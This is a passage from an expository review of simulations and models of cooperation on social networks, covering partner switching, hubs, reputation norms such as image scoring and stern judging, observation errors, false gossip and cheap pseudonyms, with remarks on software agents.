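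The effects were larger on the ring than on the lattice because the intact ring has tighter clusters and much longer paths. The results were similar when the cooperators started in blocks of nine, and when agents were more likely, but not certain, to copy high earners. In the second case, however, cooperation lasted only when the temptation to defect was lower.

### One agent that many others copy

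In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (2002), Kim, Trusina and colleagues simulated a lattice of 1,024 agents with eight neighbours each, and added shortcuts without removing any links. One agent also had one-way links to about 200 others. Those others counted it as a neighbour and could copy it, but its own payoff and choices depended only on its ordinary neighbours. Agents occasionally switched strategy at random. Payoffs were averaged per neighbour, so extra links did not automatically raise them.

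At T = 1.3, cooperation stayed close to 76% without the influential agent, but with it cooperation collapsed at irregular intervals and then recovered. A collapse began when the influential agent was defecting and happened to have seven cooperating neighbours out of eight. Its average payoff was then 7 × 1.3/8 = 1.14, more than the maximum of 1 a cooperator can earn. Every agent that could see it copied it in the next round, and their neighbours soon followed. With only five cooperating neighbours, it would have earned 0.81, and many agents would have had a cooperating neighbour that earned more.

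The collapse did not last, because defectors surrounded by defectors earn nothing, and cooperation gradually returned from the areas that still had clusters of cooperators. Collapses were rare, with an average wait between them of about 1,950 rounds without shortcuts and about 990 with them, so shortcuts made the influential agent's surroundings reach the dangerous state more often. Collapses also occurred when the influential agent always defected.

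In the text of their paper, Kim and colleagues report that shortcuts slowed recovery at a temptation of T = 1.3, where cooperation is normally high, and sped it up at T = 1.45, where cooperation is about 60%. They reason that an added link is more likely to expose a cooperator to a defector where cooperators are common. A caption in the paper swaps the two temptations, so we can be more confident that both effects occurred than about which occurred at which temptation.

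### Why the simulations disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Masuda and Aihara's small-world networks did well because they reached a good state quickly, while Abramson and Kuperman measured only the share of defectors after a long run. By that measure, Masuda and Aihara also found less cooperation on small-world networks than on the intact ring at medium temptations. The number of partners also explains some of the disagreement. Masuda and Aihara used eight partners, and Abramson and Kuperman found only a small peak in defection with that number.

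The effect of the update rule is clearest in a simulation by Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (*Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, 2012). Like Abramson and Kuperman, they rewired a ring of 1,000 agents with four partners each on average, and added up each agent's payoffs. With b = 1.8 and c = 0.3, a defector earned 1.8 from a cooperator, and two cooperators earned 1.5 each. The ratio of these payoffs is again 1.2, and the only difference from Abramson and Kuperman's payoffs is that an exploited cooperator has a small loss. But the agents used death-birth updating, and none switched strategy at random.

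| Network | Defectors when agents copy the best-paid neighbour | Defectors under death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | about 20% | 20% |
| Rewiring 0.1 | nearly 40% | 32% |
| Random | about 20% | 34% |

In both simulations, moderate rewiring increases defection, but cooperation recovers on the random network only in the first, possibly because rewiring leaves some agents with more partners than others. As in the ring example, a cooperator with five or more cooperating partners can earn more than a nearby defector with four. If agents always copy their highest-earning neighbour, everyone around this cooperator will copy it, whereas under death-birth updating they are only more likely to do so. Masuda and Aihara's results fit this explanation, since their agents all had the same number of partners and cooperation did not recover at high rewiring. However, no simulation described here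 tests the explanation directly, and the random switches in Abramson and Kuperman's model could also contribute.

The available moves also matter. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks* (2005), Wu, Xu and colleagues let agents opt out of the game for a fixed payoff of 0.3. They used averaged payoffs and added shortcuts to a lattice of 40,000 agents. At a temptation of only 1.02, the fewest agents opted out on small-world networks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts helped cooperation spread. At high temptations, or on very random networks, most agents opted out. An exploited agent that can opt out does not have to become a defector, and allowing this may be more realistic for software agents that can decline a trade.

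### Hubs

If extra partners give cooperators an advantage, networks with large hubs should favour cooperation even more. In 2005, Santos and Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks. They built these by adding agents one at a time, with each new agent more likely to link to agents that already had many links. The more a neighbour's total payoff exceeded an agent's own, the more likely the agent was to copy that neighbour. Cooperation dominated across the whole range of temptations they tried.

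The mechanism works through the hubs' effect on their own partners. Suppose a hub that cooperates is linked to a hub that defects, and each has 100 other partners with only two or three links each. Half of each hub's other partners cooperate, and T = 1.5.

1. The cooperating hub earns 50 and the defecting hub earns 76.5. An agent with three links can earn at most 4.5, so the small partners of both hubs tend to copy their hub.
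2. The cooperating hub's partners become cooperators. When 90 of them cooperate, it earns 90.
3. The defecting hub's partners become defectors. When only ten still cooperate, it earns 1.5 from each of them and 1.5 from the other hub, or 16.5 in total.
4. The defecting hub compares itself with the cooperating hub and is now likely to copy it. As a cooperator it earns 11, still more than its small partners, so they begin to copy it too.

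A hub's partners come to copy its strategy, so a defecting hub loses its payoff as they defect too, while a cooperating hub's payoff grows as they start to cooperate. In the early rounds, defection gives the hub a higher payoff, so this result depends on hubs copying one another slowly and influencing other agents quickly.

Santos and colleagues (2006) compared networks that differed in how unequally links were distributed among agents. More inequality favoured cooperation in all the social dilemmas they studied. Clustering can also give cooperators some protection. According to *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018), many real networks have both hubs and tight neighbourhoods, and cooperators there can survive in groups of agents that are close to one another, much as they do on a lattice.

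The advantage of hubs depends on agents adding up their payoffs. With summed payoffs, a cooperating hub with 90 cooperators among its 101 partners earns 90, while a small partner that defects against two cooperators earns 3. If agents instead compare average payoffs per partner, the hub earns 90/101, or 0.89, and the small partner earns 1.5, so the hub may copy the partner's defection. Averaging removes the hub's influence and leaves it vulnerable, because it has so many partners from which to pick up defection. Allen and colleagues also used averages, under weak selection, and their results gave little support to the idea that unequal networks favour cooperation in general.

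Costs for maintaining links have a similar effect. If each link costs an agent 0.6 per round, the cooperating hub in the first step above earns 50 − 60.6, or about −11. All its small partners earn more than it does, so they have no reason to copy it, and the cooperating cluster never forms. A smaller cost would reduce the hub's lead without reversing it. If every agent had the same number of links, the cost would change nothing, because it would lower all payoffs equally.

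Whether to sum or average AI agents' payoffs depends on what the agents can observe and imitate. Agents that copy the system with the highest total revenue would give hubs great influence, but agents that compare profit per transaction would not. People may make neither comparison, and experiments have tested whether hubs help them cooperate.

Even with summed payoffs, hubs have a limited ability to sustain cooperation when agents have many partners on average. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that unequal numbers of links could not sustain cooperation by themselves on densely connected networks. Cooperators survived on these networks only if agents could also change their links.

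## Models in which agents switch partners by reputation

In 2006, Santos and colleagues simulated agents that could replace their partners but had no reputation records. Each agent knows only how its own partners behave. A link to a cooperator gives a higher payoff than a link to a defector, whatever the agent's own strategy, so every agent tries to keep its cooperating partners and replace the others.

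### The speed of partner switching

The population has 1,000 agents. At the start, half of them cooperate, and all have the same number of links to random others. The program then repeats two kinds of event:

- Strategy update: a random agent compares its total payoff with that of a random partner and may copy it under the Fermi rule.
- Link update: if a cooperator has a link to a defector, it may move that link to one of the defector's other partners. If two defectors share a link, one of them moves it in the same way. Links between cooperators stay in place.

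The defector's other partners are a sensible place to look, because the defector has been seeking out cooperators too.

The Fermi rule also determines whether a cooperator can leave a defector, so the agent that earns more is more likely to get its way. If b = 2, c = 1 and each agent has 30 partners, half of them cooperators, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector earns 30. The simulations mostly used β = 0.005, which gives payoffs little influence, so the cooperator still leaves in 46% of cases.

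Cooperators with 30 partners each died out when links never changed, but they eliminated the defectors when links were updated more than about four times as often as strategies. The b/c > k rule for fixed networks would require a benefit-to-cost ratio above 30, but a ratio of 2 was enough when links could change.

Four link updates for every strategy update is a slow rate when agents have many partners. If 1,000 agents have 30 partners each, they share 15,000 links. In the time it takes the average agent to reconsider its strategy once, there are 4,000 link updates, so only about a quarter of the links come up for review if all are equally likely to be chosen. The critical speed rises with the number of partners, because there are more links to review. It falls when payoffs have less influence, because cooperators then survive longer despite earning less.

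Partner switching also creates hubs, and the largest ones appear near the critical speed. Few cooperators survive at that speed, and the other agents move their links to them. At higher speeds, more cooperators survive and share the links. Since an agent's payoffs add up across its links, a cooperating hub earns a lot and others tend to copy it, so this network structure supports cooperation.

Santos and colleagues chose the speed of switching in their model. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008), agents instead differ in how readily they cut a bad link, and this readiness evolves along with cooperation. Cooperators and defectors then compete to adjust their links ever faster, so a speed that protects cooperators at first may be too slow once defectors speed up.

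### How fast switching changes the game

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak showed in *Coevolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006) that we don't need to follow each link if links change much faster than strategies. Any two agents then connect and separate many times between strategy updates, so what one earns from the other is the ordinary payoff multiplied by the share of time they are linked. The table gives these payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with pairs of cooperators linked 90% of the time and all other pairs 30%.

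| Own strategy, other's strategy | Payoff while linked | Share of time linked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 30% | −0.3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 30% | 0 |

The last column describes a different game, called a stag hunt. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting yields 0.9, so mutual cooperation is stable. Against a defector, defecting yields more (0 compared with −0.3), so mutual defection is stable too. The outcome depends on where the population starts.

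If a share x of a large population cooperates, the average cooperator earns 1.8x − 0.3(1 − x) and the average defector earns 0.9x. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.25. Cooperators earn more and take over when x is above 0.25, and they die out when it is below.

These percentages require large differences in how long links last. If two unlinked agents take ten days on average to form a link, links between cooperators must last 90 days and all other links about four. In general, the share of cooperators needed is

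cf/((b − c)(g − f)),

where g is the share of time that two cooperators are linked and f is the share for a cooperator and a defector. With g at 90%, lowering f from 30% to 10% reduces the starting share from 25% to about 6%. Raising f to 50% increases it to 63%, and at 60% cooperators can't win from any start.

Fast switching therefore protects cooperation once it is common, but a few cooperators in a large population would still fail. Santos and colleagues began their simulations with half the agents cooperating, so they did not test whether cooperation could spread from a few agents.

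The calculation also assumes that agents add up their payoffs from all partners. A defector loses here mainly because it has fewer partners, even though it earns more from each cooperating partner than a cooperator does. If agents compared average payoffs per partner, defectors would do better in this example at every value of x. Partner switching may therefore do little to support cooperation among AI agents that judge success by profit per transaction.

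### Dropping the partner with the worst record

So far, an agent learns what a new partner is like only after linking to it. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, added reputation scores that agents consult when they switch. An agent either imitates a partner's strategy or changes one of its partners. In the second case, it drops the partner with the lowest reputation and finds a replacement in one of two ways:

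- It links to the agent with the highest reputation among its partners' partners.
- It links to an agent drawn at random from the entire population.

In these simulations, cooperation could prevail, but agents had to switch partners more often when the temptation to defect was larger or the network was denser. Both effects make sense if agents need to leave defectors before they start copying them. A larger temptation makes defectors look more successful, so their partners are likely to copy them sooner. On a denser network, each agent has more links to defectors to replace. If half of an agent's partners are defectors, it needs two switches to replace them when it has four partners, and ten when it has 20. Cooperation also rose when agents chose new partners more often from among their partners' partners, and it did much worse when agents switched without using reputation.

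A rough calculation shows how much reputation scores can improve the choice of a new partner. Suppose only 10% of agents cooperate, and they are scattered at random, so a randomly chosen stranger has a 10% chance of being a cooperator. An agent with four partners, each of whom has three others, can choose among up to 12 partners' partners. If there are 12, the chance that at least one cooperates is 72%, and reliable scores would let the agent choose a cooperator whenever there is one.

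The advantage of partners' partners over strangers could thus come from their being nearby or from how they are chosen. The agent picks the best of several partners' partners by their records, but accepts a stranger without seeing its record. The finding is therefore weak evidence that being nearby makes partners better. A fairer test would let agents choose the best-rated of a dozen strangers. In Roberts's simulations, agents could search the whole group for someone with a good score, and 96% of moves were cooperative.

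Local search can fail in clustered populations. An agent surrounded by defectors may find that all its partners' partners also defect, so switching to the best-rated of them does not help. It can then find a cooperator only by linking to a stranger.

### Strangers as a source of long-range links

A link to a partner's partner closes a triangle and so adds to clustering. A link to a random stranger is usually a shortcut, like those that Watts–Strogatz rewiring creates.

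A small share of switches to strangers is enough to change the network. If 1,000 agents on a ring have ten partners each, there are 5,000 links between them. If each agent then switches partners ten times and 2% of those 10,000 switches go to strangers, they create up to 200 shortcuts, or 4% of all links. That is well within the range that produces a small-world network, so even agents that nearly always choose local partners can end up only a few steps from everyone else.

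Unlike shortcuts on a fixed network, these can be cut by the agents they connect. In the earlier ring example, a link from a lone defector to a distant cooperator, X, started a second patch of defectors when X copied its new partner. If X could switch partners, it might drop the defector before copying it. A shortcut between two cooperators would survive, and on the ring such a link kept nearby cooperators from imitating a defector. Switching by reputation probably leaves more helpful shortcuts than harmful ones, although neither result from Fu and colleagues measures this directly.

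X has to switch partners before it copies the defector, so the speed of switching relative to copying matters here too. X must also recognize that its partner is a defector, which is harder if the record contains errors or lies or if the partner has taken a new identity.

### How long old conduct should count

Fu and colleagues also studied discounting, in which old conduct counts for less than recent conduct. Without it, an agent can keep a good reputation long after it begins to defect. For example, if a score rises by one whenever an agent cooperates and never falls, an agent that cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects keeps its score of 100. A newcomer that cooperates every round needs 100 rounds to match it, and until then, agents that choose by score would prefer the defector.

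Now suppose every score loses 10% of its value each round before the program adds the new point. The long-time cooperator has a score of about 10. After it defects for seven rounds, its score is 4.8, while a newcomer that cooperated in those rounds has 5.2. Discounting limits how long an agent can benefit from past cooperation, but it also discards evidence. A reliable agent that fails to deliver for seven rounds because of a technical fault also drops below the newcomer. The best discount depends on how often agents change their strategies and how often a single observation is misleading.

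Reputation can also prompt an agent to leave all its partners at once. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2012), agents tended to move to a new place if their neighbours had low reputations. This promoted cooperation when the population was fairly dense and the temptation to defect was not very large. Cooperation was more common when agents were more sensitive to reputation in deciding whether to move.

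### Reputation and hubs

When many agents choose partners by the same records, those with the best records collect the most links. Du and Fu (2011) studied the resulting networks in *Partner Selection Shapes the Strategic and Topological Evolution of Cooperation*. As in the 2008 model, an agent replaces a cut link by connecting to either a friend of a friend, preferring those with high reputations, or a random agent from the rest of the population. A few successful agents became hubs, and the number of partners varied greatly between agents.

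The networks were often disassortative, meaning that agents with many links mostly had partners with few. Du and Fu describe this as a hierarchy of leaders and followers. A cooperating hub attracts partners, who copy it and raise its payoff further, as on fixed networks with hubs. Cooperation becomes dominant through this feedback between reputation, links and payoff.

The earlier models with hubs started with an unequal network. Here, the agents create it themselves, and they become hubs by cooperating. But the population then depends on a few agents. If a hub defects, its partners may copy it before its reputation falls far enough for them to leave. The feedback also requires hubs that can serve any number of partners. A software agent with limited computing time would have to turn some away, and those turned away would settle for partners with weaker records.

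### Choosing members of a group

Many tasks involve more than two agents. In a public goods game, each member of a group can contribute to a common pot. The pot then grows by a fixed factor, and all members get an equal share whether or not they contributed. A cooperator can't withhold help from one defector without withholding it from everyone else, so it matters whom the group admits.

Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, simulated about 200 agents with public image scores between −5 and 5. An agent contributes if the average score of the other members reaches its personal threshold. After ten rounds, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to pass on their thresholds to the next generation, whose image scores start at zero.

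Each group starts with three quarters of its members, who at first belong to no other group, and then recruits the rest from outside. A group of 20, for example, has 15 original members and five recruits. In one version, the group chooses recruits at random. In the other, it admits only candidates with a positive score, unless no candidate has one.

Cooperation ended up lower with random recruits than in a population without fixed groups. When groups selected their recruits, everyone cooperated after about ten generations, even in groups of 20. An agent with a good score gets into several groups and earns something from each. Changing the share of recruits made no difference, so a group can apparently prevent defection by choosing only a few of its members. The most generous agents, which contribute whatever the others' scores are, also survived. In the versions without partner selection,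 the survivors were usually agents that required an average score of at least zero.

However, contributors in these simulations lost very little. The growth factor was 0.85 times the group size, so in a group of 20, a contribution of 1 grew to 17 and returned 0.85 to the contributor. The contributor lost 0.15, and the other 19 members together gained 16.15. Vilone and colleagues also tried a fixed factor of 3 in a population without partner selection. At that factor, a contributor in a group of 20 loses 0.85, and cooperation fell sharply as group size increased. The success of partner selection in groups of 20 doesn't show that it would sustain cooperation despite this larger loss.

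Agents on small-world networks also reached full cooperation in this game without choosing partners, but far more slowly. They took about 100 generations in groups of four and up to thousands in larger populations.

### Well-connected networks that collapse

In the models above, more links to cooperators mean higher payoffs, and cooperation seems to strengthen itself. Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, describe a population where the same growth in links leads to its downfall. At each step, a newcomer joins and a random agent leaves:

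1. The newcomer picks a role model. Agents with higher total payoffs are more likely to be chosen.
2. It copies the role model's strategy, with a very small chance of adopting the other one.
3. It links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's partners with probability q.

In a typical simulation with 100 agents, b/c was 3, p was 0.6 and q was 0.85. For long periods, nearly everyone cooperated and had many links. Then a defector would appear, the population would switch to defection, and the network would fragment. After a while, cooperators would rebuild it.

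A defector's advantage over a cooperator grows with the number of links. With c = 1, a defector whose partners all cooperate earns 3 from each, and a cooperator in the same position earns 2. If each has four partners, the totals are 12 and 8, and under the simulation's weak selection, the defector is only 4% more likely than the cooperator to become a role model. With 50 partners each, the totals are 150 and 100, and the defector is 64% more likely to become one. Newcomers who copy the defector also link to its partners, which gives them cooperators to exploit.

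Once everyone defects, all payoffs are zero, and newcomers choose role models regardless of how many links those agents have. Departing agents then remove more links than newcomers add, and the network breaks up. Recovery begins when a rare cooperator attracts a cooperating newcomer. The two help each other, earn more than the isolated defectors and attract others. Recovery is slow at first because a lone cooperator earns no more than anyone else, but then the numbers of cooperators and links rise together.

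The probability q sets the trade-off between stability and total payoff. At q = 0.6, cooperators form separate clusters that defectors can't easily reach. Collapses and recoveries are about a hundred times rarer than at 0.3 or 0.75, but total payoffs are low because agents have few partners. Prosperity, the total payoff as a share of what a fully connected population of cooperators would earn, peaks close to the value of q where collapses and recoveries are most frequent. When q is close to 1, each agent is linked to almost every other and defectors dominate.

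Cavaliere and colleagues also derive a critical ratio for weak selection. For a large population with rare random changes of strategy, b/c must exceed

(3 + 3v + v²)/(2v + v²),

where v = N(1 − q). With 100 agents and q = 0.85, v is 15 and the ratio is about 1.07. The simulated population had a ratio of 3 and still collapsed repeatedly. This is possible because the criterion is again a long-run share of cooperators above one half, which leaves room for periods when they are gone. Payoffs in the well-connected periods are also too large for weak selection to be a good approximation.

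This doesn't contradict the results for reputation, because no agent in the model can refuse or cut a link, and newcomers choose role models by payoff instead of past conduct. A defector can therefore attract newcomers for as long as it succeeds. The model fits a market that ranks agents by revenue better than one that ranks them by how they have treated their partners. It does show that good connections among cooperators don't protect them on their own. If records fail to expose a defector, a dense network gives it more partners to exploit.

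### Changes that agents don't control

Links can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, for example when a platform reassigns tasks or a server fails. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, found that such changes can help cooperators, although we might expect them to do harm by breaking up cooperators' clusters.

The main example has two groups joined by a single link, one a star and the other a clique. The groups swap structures at random times that don't depend on who cooperates. Selection is weak, as in the formulas for fixed networks.

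If the network never changes, selection can't favour cooperation among 17 or more agents, however large the benefit. If it changes about as often as each agent updates its strategy, selection favours cooperation in large populations when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is above about 7. Alternating between two networks can thus support cooperation even when neither network can alone. The required ratio is still higher than the 4.26 needed on a fixed regular network of 100 agents with four partners each.

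Su and colleagues find this benefit in a large class of networks made up of distinct communities, but they cite earlier work in which switching between two random networks tended to reduce cooperation compared with staying on either one. A platform that reshuffles its agents' partners could therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on which networks it switches between.

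## Models of what a reputation record contains and how it fails

Agents that choose partners by reputation need records that distinguish cooperators from defectors. A simple image score can fail to do this because it drops whenever an agent refuses to cooperate, regardless of what the partner did before.

### Counting good acts

In the version of image scoring that Roberts used, an agent's score depends only on its last act, and is 1 if it helped and −1 if it refused.

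Suppose A, a reliable cooperator, has to decide whether to help D, a known defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing saves A 1 but gives it a bad score. If even one other agent then refuses to help A because of that score, A loses 3, so A does better by helping D. But if everyone reasons this way, D collects 3 from each of them while giving nothing, and a good score is no longer worth having.

If A refuses anyway, B may see A's bad score and refuse to help A, which gives B a bad score too. C may then refuse B. All three wanted to cooperate with cooperators, but they now have bad scores, like D.

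### Recording whom the agent faced

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule called standing, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* compares with image scoring. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. An agent that refuses to help someone in bad standing keeps its good standing, so A can refuse D without giving B a reason to refuse A. This prevents the chain of refusals from starting.

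For this, the record must also include the recipient's standing at the time of the act. A written report can provide this context too, as in the gossip between language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026).

*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four rules of this kind. The table shows an agent's reputation after each act.

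| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) gave stern judging its name and found that it emerged in a model of evolution within and between groups. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2016) compared all 16 rules that use only the act and the recipient's reputation. With a public record, stern judging produced the most cooperation overall.

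A rule for judging can also take into account the acting agent's own reputation. It must then judge each of eight possible situations as good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. An agent also needs a rule for acting, which says whether to help in each of the four combinations of its own and its partner's reputation. There are 2⁴ = 16 of these, which makes 4,096 possible pairs of rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains that only eight pairs, the "leading eight", keep a cooperative population stable against agents that follow any other rule for acting.

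According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), these eight norms agree on five of the eight situations:

- An agent that helps a good agent becomes or stays good, whatever its own reputation was (two situations).
- An agent that refuses a good agent becomes or stays bad (two situations).
- A good agent that refuses a bad agent stays good.

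The leading eight norms differ in the other three cases, which all involve a bad recipient. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. Image scoring and shunning aren't among them, because under both a good agent loses its good reputation by refusing to help a bad one. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out which norms are stable under a public record with errors, and their conditions reproduce the leading eight.

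### Choosing a partner instead of refusing one

Roberts argues that agents don't need the more detailed record if they can choose whom to help, because A can then help an agent with a good score instead of refusing D.

In his simulations with assigned partners, cooperation was 85% under a standing rule and 52% under image scoring. Letting agents choose their partners raised it to 96% under both, so recording whom each agent had faced then made almost no difference. This is because the agents who received help had much better scores when partners were chosen, averaging 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.13 when partners were assigned.

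The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Agents know the scores of everyone in their group, and the scores are correct.
- The group contains enough good candidates. Cooperation was still 95% in groups of ten but fell to 71% in groups of four.
- Searching is cheap. When each rejected candidate halved the agent's chance of playing at all, cooperation fell to 80%. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, it was 72%.
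- Agents actually use their power to choose. When choosiness had to evolve, only about half of the agents were choosy, and cooperation averaged 88%.

Cooperation stayed well above 52% in all these variations, so the result doesn't depend on free search or on every agent being choosy. The assumption that scores are correct is more doubtful, and Roberts did not vary it.

### Observation errors

Suppose every agent helps those with a good score and refuses the rest, and 5% of acts enter a public record wrongly. Under image scoring, an agent gets a bad score if it refuses a bad-scored agent and the entry is correct, or if it helps a good-scored agent and the entry is wrong. If a share x of agents have bad scores, the share after the next round of acts is

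0.95x + 0.05(1 − x).

This equals x only when x is one half. If everyone starts with a good score, about a third have bad scores after ten acts each, and the share then approaches 50%. Eventually half of all acts are refusals, even though the population contains no defectors. A lower error rate only delays this. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* also reports that image scoring cannot stabilize cooperation once errors occur.

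Simple standing and stern judging limit the damage because an agent that refuses a bad agent stays good. Every correctly recorded act then leads to a good reputation, so a wrongly blamed agent recovers with its next one, and only 5% of agents are bad at any time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff is 1.9 per round, compared with 1 under image scoring and 2 without errors.

Partner choice should have a similar effect even with image scores. An agent that can always find a recipient with a good score never has to refuse anyone, so one wrong entry doesn't lead to another.

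### Private records that diverge

Agents that use one public record all share its errors, so they still agree about reputations. If agents keep their own records, an error in one creates a disagreement, which can lead to more disagreements.

Suppose X and Y both use stern judging, and X wrongly believes that B is bad. They both see what A does when it deals with B. If A helps B, Y concludes that A is good and X concludes that A is bad. If A refuses, they reach the opposite conclusions. Either way, they disagree about A, and they will disagree about the next agent that deals with A. Under simple standing, an agent that helps anyone is good, so the disagreement spreads only if A refuses.

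Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight under these conditions. In a well-mixed population of 50, other agents had a 90% chance of seeing each act and misread it 5% of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, each norm competed separately against unconditional cooperators and defectors, and agents tended to copy those who earned more. The table shows the judgment each norm prescribes in the three situations where the eight differ, and how much of the time agents used each norm in the long run.

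| Norm | Good agent helps bad | Bad agent helps bad | Bad agent refuses bad | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89% |
| Unnamed | good | good | bad | 30% |
| Staying | good | bad | bad | 24% |
| Judging | bad | bad | bad | 50%, without cooperation |
| Simple standing | good | good | good | under 1% |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good | under 1% |
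| Unnamed | good | bad | good | under 1% |
| Unnamed | bad | good | good | under 1% |

Under the last four norms, a bad agent can become good by refusing another bad agent, which an unconditional defector does whenever it meets another defector. In mixed populations, agents using these norms considered 31% to 50% of the defectors good. Once defectors had taken over, the norms could hardly ever return.

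Judging instead fails because no act can change the mind of an observer that believes everyone is bad. Such an observer sees every act as one bad agent dealing with another. An observer comes to consider good agents bad when they help someone it wrongly considers bad. Staying, which Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, avoids this by leaving an agent's reputation unchanged after it deals with someone the observer considers bad.

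Even when everyone used consistent standing and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%. Populations recover from a single disagreement under this norm, but so slowly that new errors accumulate.

Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about simple standing. They placed 400 agents on a ring and set the error rate at 1%. Without reputations, almost no one cooperated. With a public record, both stern judging and simple standing could produce nearly full cooperation. With private records, cooperation under stern judging collapsed unless benefits were high and agents had few partners, but simple standing still supported cooperation for a wide range of benefits and numbers of partners.

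The lower error rate may explain part of the difference from Hilbe and colleagues' result. The starting point may also matter, because simple standing may be good at preserving cooperation but poor at restoring it. About a third of the agents on the ring used the norm from the beginning, whereas Hilbe and colleagues measured the long run, in which the norm also had to come back after defectors had won.

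The most direct remedy is a shared record. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that discussion between agents could also align their opinions, but they did not test this. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) instead propose that agents keep numerical scores.

### False praise and false blame

Agents may also lie. The victim of a false accusation loses 3 for every agent that refuses to help because of it, while the accuser loses nothing. If the two compete for partners, the accuser may even gain the ones the victim loses. False praise lets a defector attract cooperators. Honest agents may keep quiet. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention that the founder of the auction site eBay had to urge users to leave negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear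 of getting it in return.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes how people guard against false gossip. They give more weight to reports from several independent sources, consider how the informant is related to the person in question, and remember which informants have been reliable. If each source is wrong 10% of the time, two independent sources are both wrong only 1% of the time. But requiring two reports lets a real defector cheat at least two partners before anyone acts, and it fails if the sources have coordinated their lies.

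### Discarded identities

An agent with a bad record can abandon its name and return under a new one. Friedman and Resnick studied this in a model where agents meet at random, see the full history of each other's current names and can change their own names for free. If names were permanent, agents could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When changing names is free, a cheater returns as a newcomer and finds new partners willing to cooperate.

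With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 2 per round. An agent that cheats once under each new name earns 3, as long as others cooperate with newcomers. The difference is c, whatever the value of b, so cheating is unprofitable only if each new name costs more than c.

The price of a name must be higher if complaints are slow to appear. If an agent gains 1 from each partner it cheats and can cheat 20 before the first complaint, a name must cost more than 20. This matters for software agents, which may be able to make many trades at once.

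Honest newcomers have to pay the same price:

- At a price of 1, an agent that stays for ten rounds keeps 19 of the 20 it earns. An agent that wants to trade only once keeps 1 of 2.
- At a price of 3, which might be necessary if complaints take three rounds to appear, an agent that wants to trade once would lose 1 and will stay away.
- An agent whose trades are a tenth of the usual size earns 0.2 per round and needs five rounds to recover a price of 1. An agent whose trades are ten times the usual size gains 10 by cheating, so the same price doesn't deter it.

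Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee often excludes some poor participants and still fails to deter the richest.

Instead of paying a fee, newcomers can accept bad treatment, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". A newcomer always cooperates, but an established agent sometimes takes the help and gives nothing back. In our example, this must happen in slightly more than a third of first meetings. Each time, the newcomer earns −1 instead of 2, so it loses about 1 per first meeting on average, the same as with the fee. But the established agent gains only 1 when the newcomer loses 3, so dues waste part of the benefit of trade. A fee avoids this waste because it only transfers money, unless it keeps people out.

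Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than dues when agents can freely take new names, the population is large, and agents occasionally make mistakes. With their payoffs (b = 2 and c = 1) and 10% of agents leaving each round, payoffs under dues are about 5% lower than under full cooperation. One alternative, in which everyone defects after any defection, sustains full cooperation if nobody makes a mistake, but cooperation collapses after the first one.

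When agents can easily change names, a record of bad conduct is less effective, because any agent whose record is worse than a blank one can start over. Standing rules are especially vulnerable because they start every newcomer in good standing. In Roberts's simulations, new agents start at zero and choosy donors look for positive scores, so a newcomer usually has to help someone before others choose it.

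Friedman and Resnick also propose that a trusted issuer give each person at most one identifier for a particular market or forum, without revealing who holds it. Other participants refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses an ordinary name, so honest newcomers take the special identifier and need no fee or dues. For software agents, the issuer would have to limit identifiers per owner, because an owner can run any number of copies of a program.

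### Many identities held by one agent

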